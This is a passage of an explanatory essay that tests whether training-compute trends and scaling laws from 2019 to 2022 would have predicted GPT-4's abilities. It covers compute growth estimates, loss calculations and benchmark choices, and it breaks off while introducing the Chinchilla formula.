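# Retrodicting AI milestones from training compute and scaling laws

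## What does the test ask, and what do its terms mean?

Retrodiction means applying a forecasting method to a past event, using only the inputs the test allows, to see whether the method would have predicted it. The event here is GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. It can then answer questions, write programs or take exams. Many AI forecasts are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2020, researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to its training compute.

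Suppose a forecaster in 2019 had known how much training compute the leading language models would use in each year up to 2023, and had applied the scaling laws to those figures. The test is whether the forecaster would have predicted a model with GPT-4's abilities for 2023.

Handing over the table separates two kinds of mistake, misjudging how fast compute will grow and misjudging what a given amount of compute will achieve. *Forecasting with regression*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, describes the standard statistical way to tell them apart. An ex-ante forecast uses only information available in advance, while an ex-post forecast uses the true later values of the predictors. Comparing the two shows whether the errors came from the predictors or from the model. If correct compute figures would have fixed the 2019 forecasts, the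 forecasters were wrong about inputs such as spending and hardware; if not, they were wrong about how compute translates into capability.

Climate scientists have run this kind of test on their own projections. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 old projections of global temperature with what later happened. Ten agreed with the observations as published, and 14 did once the comparison allowed for wrong assumptions about greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Several models from the 1970s were right partly by luck. Their estimates of how much warming a given outside influence would cause were on the high side, but they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors cancelled. Similarly, a forecaster who expected too little compute and too much ability per unit of compute could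 have predicted the date of GPT-4 correctly.

The answer matters for current forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete as a function of training compute and algorithms, and ask what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

### Compute, loss and benchmark scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the words "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose "tea" gets 0.60, "coffee" gets 0.25, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.15. If the real text continues with "tea", the model's error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.60, or 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it continues with "coffee", the error is 1.39 nats. The model's loss is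 the average of these errors over a large body of text, and lower is better. A model that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. No model can bring the loss to zero on ordinary text, because the preceding words don't always determine the next one.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with one billion parameters that trains on ten billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^19 operations, or FLOP. OpenAI's early papers measure compute in petaflop/s-days (PF-days).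 One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, the output of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, so the example model needs about 0.7 PF-days. Because these quantities vary so widely, forecasters usually use orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for the loss. In its basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, it reads

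L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute (or model size, or data), L∞ is the floor below which the loss does not go, and A and α are positive numbers that come from fitting the curve to real training runs. Subtract the floor, plot both sides on logarithmic scales, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α. The exponent tends to be small. With α at 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about a tenth of the loss above the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that the slope can differ from one regime to another, so that the formula is a local description of the runs behind it and no universal theorem. That matters a good deal for a test in which the forecaster has to extend the line over several orders of magnitude.

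Most people care less about loss itself than about downstream tasks, meaning anything other than next-token prediction that a trained model might do. They measure performance on these tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks measure nearly the same thing as the loss. One is LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports LAMBADA results for four sizes of GPT-2. From the smallest model to the largest, the average loss on the last word fell from about 3.6 to 2.2 nats, and the share of words the models got right rose from 46% to 63%. The two measures should improve together, since the task is to predict the next word.

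*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question is how many numbers there are in the list from 25 to 100, with the choices 75, 76, 22 and 23. Testers often put a few solved questions before the real one, which is called few-shot testing, and then compare the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. Random guessing scores about 25%. The answer letters are a tiny fraction of the text used to measure loss, and a scaling law doesn't determine how the model divides probability among them.

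### Three models and a chain of four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It scored far below specialised systems on tasks such as question answering and summarisation, but it had not been trained on those tasks, and OpenAI hypothesised in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that performance would rise with more compute and data. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. The largest of the eight models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and was released on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, 2023). OpenAI withheld its size and training compute, so even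 the "correct" compute table has to use an outside estimate for GPT-4, its most important row.

To get from that table to a date, the forecaster has to take four steps:

1. **Compute by year.** How much training compute will the largest language models use in each year?
2. **Loss from compute.** What loss does a scaling law give for that much compute?
3. **Score from loss.** What benchmark score goes with that loss?
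4. **Date from score.** In which year does the score first reach the level of the milestone?

The test supplies the answer to the compute step and leaves the rest to the forecaster. Scaling laws cover only the loss step. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) notes that the laws predict loss from model and dataset size but do not directly predict performance on downstream tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, therefore fitted a second curve, from loss to score, using models that already had both. It then backtested the curve by fitting it to only the weaker models and measuring how far its predictions were from the stronger models' actual scores.

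In the date step, the forecaster works backward from a target score to the loss that goes with it, then to the compute that gives this loss, and looks up the year in the table. An error in the score step becomes an error in years, and its size depends on how fast compute was growing at the time. The date step must also account for algorithmic progress, the improvements in methods and data that let a later model reach a given score with less compute.

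OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4. Shortly after training began, its researchers predicted the model's final loss from small runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate. But those runs used GPT-4's own training methods, which did not exist in 2019 and which nobody outside the company could see. The researchers also did not have to predict the year in which anyone would pay for such a model.

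### What counts as GPT-4-level, and as on time

The technical report contains dozens of scores. These are the ones that matter most for the test, plus a few that show how unevenly the model performed. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Percentiles are OpenAI's own estimates of where each result falls among human test-takers.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
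| HumanEval (Python programming) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0th–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 392 for GPT-4, 260 for GPT-3.5 | both below the 5th percentile |

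MMLU is the best main yardstick because researchers had already run it on GPT-3 and several of its successors, so a forecaster has earlier scores to extrapolate from. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. Near the top of the scale, comparing error rates is safer than comparing scores. For example, a forecast of 80% is only 6.4 points below GPT-4's score, but it implies 20 mistakes per hundred questions, while GPT-4 made fewer than 14.

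The second benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 hand-written problems in which the model must complete a Python function, which a program then runs against a set of unit tests. The professional exams are harder to use, since a model's percentile on one exam is a poor guide to its performance on other tests. GPT-4 passed the bar near the 90th percentile but solved only 3 of 45 hard problems on the coding site Leetcode. One advantage of the exams for a test about compute is that GPT-4's ability to answer their multiple-choice questions came mainly from next-token training, the stage that scaling laws describe. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on these questions, on average, before and after post-training, the later stage in which human feedback shapes a model's behaviour.

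A forecast is on time if it puts these scores between August 2022 and the end of 2023. The window opens before the release because a calculation from compute gives the date a training run ends. The calculation doesn't include the seven months OpenAI then took to test, adjust and launch the model.

### Three information cutoffs

It is better to run the test at three information cutoffs, each a date after which the imagined forecaster may read nothing new except the compute table. People usually imagine the forecaster applying the scaling laws in 2019, but Kaplan and colleagues published theirs in January 2020. MMLU appeared in September 2020 and HumanEval in July 2021, so no one in 2019 could have predicted a score of 86.4% on MMLU or 67% on HumanEval.

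At the end of 2019, the forecaster has GPT-2, its three smaller versions, and Radford and colleagues' observation that performance rose log-linearly with model size across tasks. The forecaster could fit a personal scaling law to these four models, but the published one is not yet available. Of the measures in the table, only the human exams exist in some form, and the GPT-2 paper contains no exam results from which to start a curve.

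By the end of 2020, the Kaplan laws, GPT-3 and MMLU are all public. The loss step has solid support for the first time, but the score step has only one informative data point, which is very little to fit a curve to. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on MMLU. The three with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, no better than guessing, and only the largest scored clearly above chance, at 43.9%.

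A forecaster with a spring 2022 cutoff could use *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which revised the scaling laws that March. Researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, a balance known as compute-optimal. Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% on MMLU. HumanEval also existed by then. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 solved none of its problems, while Codex, a far smaller GPT model given further training on public code, solved 28.8%. These early scores are a poor guide to compute because the change in training data made the difference. Success from this cutoff would also be less impressive, because the forecaster is looking only a year ahead and GPT-4 was due to finish training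 that August.

### How hindsight gets in

Anyone who runs the test today knows the result, and that knowledge can influence the forecast at several points. Under the textbook rule in *Forecasting with regression*, an ex-post forecast may use later values of the predictors but not of the variable being predicted. This rule is easy to follow when fitting a curve, because one can leave GPT-4 out of the data, but much harder when choosing which curve to fit. A straight line and an S-curve fit four points about equally well, and someone who remembers GPT-4's score of 86.4% will tend to find good reasons for choosing whichever comes closer to it. Hausfather and colleagues raise a similar concern about climate models that reproduce the past, since their builders may have tuned them with knowledge of that past. They therefore scored only projections published before the events.

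The choice of benchmark also leaks knowledge of later results. SuperGLUE, a language test from 2019, would have looked like a sensible target at the time, but models were essentially at human level on it about a year later. MMLU seems the natural benchmark now partly because models' scores on it happened to rise from chance to near-expert over exactly the years in question.

A reconstruction can also take for granted the decision to look at scaled-up language models at all. Gwern Branwen, an essayist and early champion of scaling, recalls in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that the first consensus on GPT-3 was disappointment at moderate gains from a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Half a year later, by the same account, researchers were explaining how obvious the result had been. Branwen had a side in that argument, and the account is a recollection, not a survey. Still, it is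 a reason to be suspicious of any reconstruction in which a forecaster in 2019 picks the right curve without hesitating.

The test gives the forecaster the true compute figures up to 2023, which unavoidably leak some information about how well the models performed. Companies do not keep multiplying their spending on models that have stopped improving, so the forecaster can guess from the growth in compute that they were satisfied with the results.

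## How fast did training compute grow, and what did forecasters in 2019 expect?

How much the compute table helps the forecaster depends on what a well-informed person in 2019 would have written in it. That person would probably have started from *AI and Compute*, which OpenAI published in May 2018. It covers well-known machine-learning results from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind released in October 2017. Training compute rose by a factor of about 300,000 between the two. OpenAI described this as a doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year (strictly, 11.5-fold). OpenAI later added results going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012.

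OpenAI based its modern trend on 15 systems, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022). It chose results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. This is a sensible way to find the projects that used the most compute, but it lets a single unusually large project near the end of the series strongly influence the slope.

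OpenAI estimated compute in two ways. When a paper described the network fully, the researchers counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, the second method gives 0.0058 PF-days and counting operations gives 0.0054. The estimate of 79 PF-days for Google's translation system includes a correction factor of about 32 for the larger dataset behind the production version. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend that spans more than five orders of magnitude.

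### Extending the trend to GPT-4

A forecaster could extend the trend from AlphaGo Zero. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives its training compute as 1,860 PF-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, 58 months after AlphaGo Zero's release. Growth of ten times a year over that period would multiply training compute by 68,000, to 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. The 3.4-month doubling time would give 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP.

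Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the extrapolation is too high by a factor of 550 to 1,100. The trend would have reached GPT-4's compute after only two years, in late 2019, so a forecaster who believed it would have expected a training run of that size almost immediately.

By 2021 the largest runs had clearly fallen below this trend. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Lyzhov, who added seven newer systems and found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That is less than one doubling in 31 months, where the trend implied nine.

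Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report with the same title as OpenAI's, nevertheless wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. The disagreement is mostly about how high to place the trend line. Their fitted trend gave about 20,000 PF-days for the day of GPT-3's release, and GPT-3 had used 3,640, which put it about eight months behind the trend. A line with the same doubling time that starts at AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 gives around a million PF-days for the same day, because AlphaGo Zero used about fifty times more compute than the fitted trend gives for its date. Part of that gap may be due to Lohn and Musser leaving out the compute used to generate data, since most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulated games that supplied its training data.

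Much of the thousandfold error therefore comes from starting the extrapolation at an outlier. The growth rate was also too high, since even the fitted line, extended to August 2022, gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times the estimate for GPT-4.

Sevilla and colleagues measured the rate again with 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. For most systems after 2010, they found that compute doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3 times a year. For the years OpenAI had studied, their larger dataset gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's estimate was about right for that period. Sevilla and colleagues think this faster rate came from mixing two trends. In late 2015, large companies began to train a few models with far bigger budgets than anyone else's. A single line fitted to ordinary projects followed by these large models is steeper than the trend within either group. Compute for the large models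 alone doubled every 9.9 months. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on 16 large systems, which the researchers picked out by eye before choosing a statistical threshold to match. They also found that a straight line fits the record-setting models since 2016 much better when AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master are left out.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with about three times as many compute estimates. It recommended a growth rate of four to five times a year and found that growth among the ten largest models at any time had slowed around 2018. One possible cause is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at roughly 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation. Its current figure, from the November 2026 update of *Trends in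 AI*, is five times a year for the largest language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

Most of the growth rates above combine language models with programs that play games or classify images. The retrodiction is about language models, whose training compute grew differently.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
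| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 × 10^21 FLOP | Size and dataset are public, number of passes is not |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Size and number of training tokens are public |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Outside estimate; OpenAI published neither size nor compute |

The estimate of GPT-3's training compute is reliable. Multiplying six operations by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, and Lohn and Musser's figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days is the same amount in different units.

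The calculation for GPT-2 is missing one input, the number of times the model went through its training text. Forty gigabytes of text is about ten billion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, so a single pass with 1.5 billion parameters takes about one PF-day. Ten to twenty passes would take 1 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The training cost gives a rough check. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla recalls a guess by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that GPT-2 cost around $100,000 to train. Lohn and Musser price a PF-day at $450 on Google's chips running at full speed. At a more realistic third of full speed, $100,000 buys about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The true figure is probably between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP.

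The estimate for GPT-4 can be checked against hardware. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, puts the training cluster at about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each able to perform 3 × 10^14 operations a second. At a third of their peak speed, these chips would need a little over three months to perform 2 × 10^25 operations, a believable length for a training run. OpenAI has not confirmed the chip count, and it found in 2018 that such estimates can easily be off by a factor of two. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an error of that size shifts the date by about five months.

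Some other models of this size can't be used in the table because their compute was estimated from benchmark scores, so they can't test whether compute predicts scores. Epoch AI estimated compute this way for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, because it had too little information about the model.

Training compute rose by about four orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. People sometimes say this took three and a half years, which is the time from GPT-2's announcement to the end of GPT-4's training and implies growth of 14 times a year. Measured from release to release, it took four years and a month, or 9.6 times a year. That rate is very close to the trend OpenAI had published in 2018, which the field as a whole had already stopped following. Epoch AI found a similar rate, 9.5 times a year, for a wider set of notable language models from 2017 to 2024. For OpenAI's main GPT models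 alone, it estimated 10.9 times a year, but with only five models the 90% interval runs from 4 to 63.

Language models could grow this fast because they started with far less compute than the largest AI systems. OpenAI's 2018 analysis lists the Transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, in an appendix, among results that had needed only modest compute. The original 2017 version took 0.089 PF-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used in the same year. Companies that could already afford to train an AlphaGo Zero therefore had a lot of room to enlarge their language models before they needed a record budget. GPT-3 used up that room, and growth then slowed. Compute rose about 150-fold in the 15 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but only 64-fold in the almost three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 4.4 times a year. Epoch AI's data show the same slowdown for the ten largest language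 models, starting around mid-2020.

A forecaster's entry in the GPT-4 row would therefore have depended heavily on which series they chose. The growth rates in the GPT-3 rows below are Epoch AI's estimates from data up to mid-2020. The higher rate is for the largest models, and the lower is for notable models in general.

| Starting point | Growth per year | Compute in August 2022 | Compared with 2 × 10^25 |
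|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 10× | 1.1 × 10^28 | 550 times too high |
| Lohn and Musser's fitted line | 11.5× | 4 × 10^26 | 20 times too high |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 10× | 6 × 10^24 | 3 times too low |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 6.9× | 2.2 × 10^25 | about right |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.2× | 4 × 10^24 | 5 times too low |

The GPT-2 row is the exception. Someone in 2019 who applied OpenAI's trend to GPT-2 would have expected a training run of GPT-4's size in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release. Allowing for uncertainty about GPT-2's compute, the date falls between mid-2022 and mid-2023. But this forecaster would have been right by luck, because OpenAI's analysis wasn't specifically about language models and the steady tenfold growth it assumes never happened. The compute step is much easier with an information cutoff at the end of 2020, since GPT-3 is an obvious starting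 point and extrapolating from it at ordinary growth rates gives a result within a factor of five of the right answer. However, Epoch AI calculated those rates in 2024, from a database that nobody had in 2020.

### Two readings of the same trend

People who accepted OpenAI's numbers drew opposite conclusions from them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented the trend to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2018 as a reason to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously in the near term. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he expected the trend to continue, helped by more than 45 start-ups that were designing AI chips, with substantial increases in compute every year for at least five years. He left open whether that would be enough for AGI, writing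 that "it seems unwise to be too confident in either direction". A year later, when Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, he put a neural network as big as the human brain about five orders of magnitude away, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*. Growth of that size would take five years at ten times a year.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, saw the same growth as a reason to be less optimistic about AI progress. If existing AI capabilities had taken far more compute than people had thought, then each unit of compute was producing less progress than they had thought. Growth that fast was also likely to end sooner. Garfinkel pointed out that researchers in other fields treat rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while the rate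 of new drugs has stayed about the same.

*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, expresses the disagreement as a formula: capability = compute × algorithms. If the estimate of compute goes up, the estimate for capability or algorithms has to change too. Garfinkel kept capability fixed and lowered the estimate for algorithms. One can also conclude that AI systems were already more capable than they looked. How far one raises the estimate of capability depends on how precisely anyone can measure it, and in early 2019 nobody could measure it very precisely, at least for general-purpose language models.

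In July 2018, Carey estimated that the growth in training compute could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 years. If compute grows tenfold every year while its price falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. Amazon and Google each spent about 2,000 times as much, $20 billion, on research and development every year, and the largest experiment would cost that much in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, as in the Manhattan Project, could sustain the trend for five or six years, and hardware a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four.

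Carey did not conclude that progress would be disappointing. On a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, 3.5 more years of the trend would give the largest experiment as much compute as a human brain uses in 18 years, about 7 million PF-days. GPT-4 used about a thirtieth of that. *On AI and Compute* preferred lower estimates of the brain's computing power, which put the 18-year milestone at roughly 10^25 FLOP, and predicted that a project would reach it within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 passed it after three and a half years. So at least one public forecast from 2019 was about right about compute, although it also predicted that human-level AI would need further advances in algorithms.

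People in industry shared the worry about cost. Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, cited OpenAI's analysis in July 2019 and said that nobody could keep up with tenfold growth each year, as VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) reports. Later that year, in remarks quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, he said that a top experiment might cost seven figures, but that nine or ten figures were impossible because nobody could afford them. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser calculated that a model on the trend line would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar could buy doubled every two years, that date would be delayed by only 11 months.

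The arithmetic was sound, and compute did stop growing tenfold a year, but this happened long before such growth became unaffordable. Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million, less than half of Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero and far below $20 billion. No company tried to spend what the trend required between 2017 and 2020, so the affordability argument correctly predicted the slowdown but didn't explain it.

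The argument was wrong about budgets. GPT-4's estimated compute would cost about $104 million at Lohn and Musser's price of $450 per PF-day, which they deliberately set low. Pesenti had ruled out nine-figure costs three years earlier. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training the largest models has since grown 3.5-fold each year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include the cost of training runs but cover far more than any single run. In 2018 OpenAI described the world's total hardware spending, a trillion dollars a year, as a distant limit. Capital spending on AI alone is now approaching that amount.

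Several of these forecasters assumed that because the trend could not last, it would soon stop, and they gave little thought to a moderate slowdown. Growth of five times a year is half the old rate, but it has still multiplied the compute of the largest language models by about 10,000 since 2020. Training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI, so companies could increase compute faster than they bought chips.

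The amount of compute used in training can't show whether Garfinkel was right to suspect that more compute was producing little progress. In 2019 there was no agreed way to predict how much a language model would improve with a thousand times more compute. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues provided a way to do so, measuring improvement by the model's loss.

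## What loss would scaling laws have predicted for GPT-4?

By the end of 2020, a forecaster with the compute table could have predicted a loss of about 1.42 nats per token for GPT-4. The law that DeepMind published in March 2022 gives 1.83, or 1.90 with other researchers' later corrections to its constants. The 2020 and 2022 figures can't be compared directly because the laws predict loss on different text, split into different tokens. A forecaster with only the information available in 2019 couldn't have calculated either prediction.

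### Laws from before 2020

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu had already found that error falls along a power law as training data grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech on larger and larger shares of standard datasets, and fitted

ε(m) = α·m^β

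where ε is the error and m the amount of training data. For models that predict the next word, β was −0.0656, on shares from 0.1% to 40% of a collection called the Billion Word Dataset. For models that predict the next character it was about −0.094, on 0.01% to 4% of the same collection. At −0.0656, ten times the data reduces the loss by 14%. The constant α depends on the dataset and the network.

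This formula doesn't include compute, but we can add it using results from the same experiments. The best model size grew roughly as the 0.69 power of the amount of data. If compute is proportional to model size times data, loss is then proportional to compute to the power −0.039. Over the four orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, loss would fall by 30%. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 gives 37%, so a careful reader of the Baidu results could have estimated the relative improvement fairly well.

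The weak point is that the Baidu language models were recurrent networks, an older design that the Transformer was replacing. Hestness and colleagues found that a better design lowers the curve without making it steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), however, found that the slopes differ and that the Transformer's advantage over a common recurrent design grows with compute. The largest Transformer in that study had 29 million parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is an extrapolation.

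In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, added model size and a floor:

ε(m, n) = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c∞

Here n is the amount of data, m is now the number of parameters, and c∞ is the error that remains however large both become. (The full version has an extra factor for models so small that they only guess.) On WikiText-103, a dataset of 100 million words, they could predict the loss of larger models to within about 5% by fitting models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. But their largest language model had 41 million parameters, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and they fitted the constants separately for each dataset. A forecaster in 2019 would have needed constants for web text. The four sizes of GPT-2 were not enough to estimate them, because all four were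 trained on the same data, and fitting the data term requires models trained on different amounts of data.

### Loss from compute alone

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published three laws for Transformers trained on web text:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute in PF-days. Each law applies when the other two quantities do not limit performance. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. None of the laws sets a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the curves were levelling off, though they noted that this had to happen eventually.

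GPT-3 was the next test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure from the straight line. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys compute laws, prints the GPT-3 fit as

L(C) = 2.57·C^(−0.048)

with C again in PF-days. GPT-3 used about 3,640 PF-days, and the outside estimate for GPT-4 comes to about 231,000. The calculation is then short:

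GPT-3: 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) = 2.57 × 0.675 = 1.73 nats

GPT-4: 2.57 × 231,000^(−0.048) = 2.57 × 0.553 = 1.42 nats

The January 2020 constants give almost the same result, 1.76 and 1.43. Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute has little effect on the predicted loss, since doubling the compute lowers it by only 0.05 nats.

The choice of fit matters more. Kaplan and colleagues also published a second compute law, with an exponent of 0.057, which gives 1.27 nats for GPT-4. It was fitted to runs that all processed the same number of tokens per update, which wasted compute in many of them. They advised using the 0.050 law for predictions because it corrects for this waste. A forecaster who overlooked the advice would have predicted a loss 0.16 nats lower than the 0.050 law gives, a difference equal to half the improvement that the 0.050 law predicts between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

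### A warning in the same paper

Kaplan and colleagues also gave a reason not to extend their compute law as far as GPT-4. They found that extra compute is best spent mostly on a larger model, with training data growing only as about C^0.27. At that rate of data growth, their data law predicts that loss falls as C^(−0.026), while their compute law predicts that it falls about twice as fast, as C^(−0.050).

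The data law gives the lowest loss any model can reach with a given amount of text. At some point the compute law predicts a loss below that limit for the available text, so the two laws can't both hold beyond it. Kaplan and colleagues put this point at around 10^4 PF-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

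The uncertainty in the crossing point is easy to reproduce with the two formulas their paper gives for the optimal amount of data. The formula in an appendix, 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 tokens, puts the crossing at about 11,000 PF-days. The similar formula in the main text, 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26, puts it at about 106,000. GPT-3 used less compute than either figure, and GPT-4 used more than both. At GPT-4's compute, the compute law gives a loss of 1.43 nats, but the data law sets a minimum of 1.54 with the appendix formula or 1.46 with the main-text formula.

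Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws must fail at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has learned everything reliable that text contains, in which case the lowest possible loss on natural language would be roughly 1.7 nats. A forecaster who took this literally at the end of 2020 would have thought that GPT-3, at 1.73 nats, was already close to that limit and that another 64-fold increase in compute would reduce the loss very little. The same paper therefore supported forecasts of both 1.42 and about 1.7 nats for GPT-4.

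The online essay *the scaling inconsistency* discusses a follow-up paper from OpenAI that proposed an explanation for the problem. The essayist recalls making a big deal of the problem when the original paper appeared.

The contradiction depends on data growing slowly. If data grows as the square root of compute, roughly the rate DeepMind recommended in 2022, the loss predicted by Kaplan and colleagues' data law falls as C^(−0.0475). This is nearly the same rate as in their compute law, so the two curves cross far beyond any conceivable training run.

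### The Chinchilla formula and its constants

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* models the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This formula has the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues used in 2019. E stands for the unpredictability of the text, and the other terms for the loss added by a finite model and by finite training. DeepMind fitted the formula to more than 400 runs, using models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters trained on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. In the experiments that held compute fixed while varying model size, the largest budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and GPT-4 used nearly 7,000 times as much.

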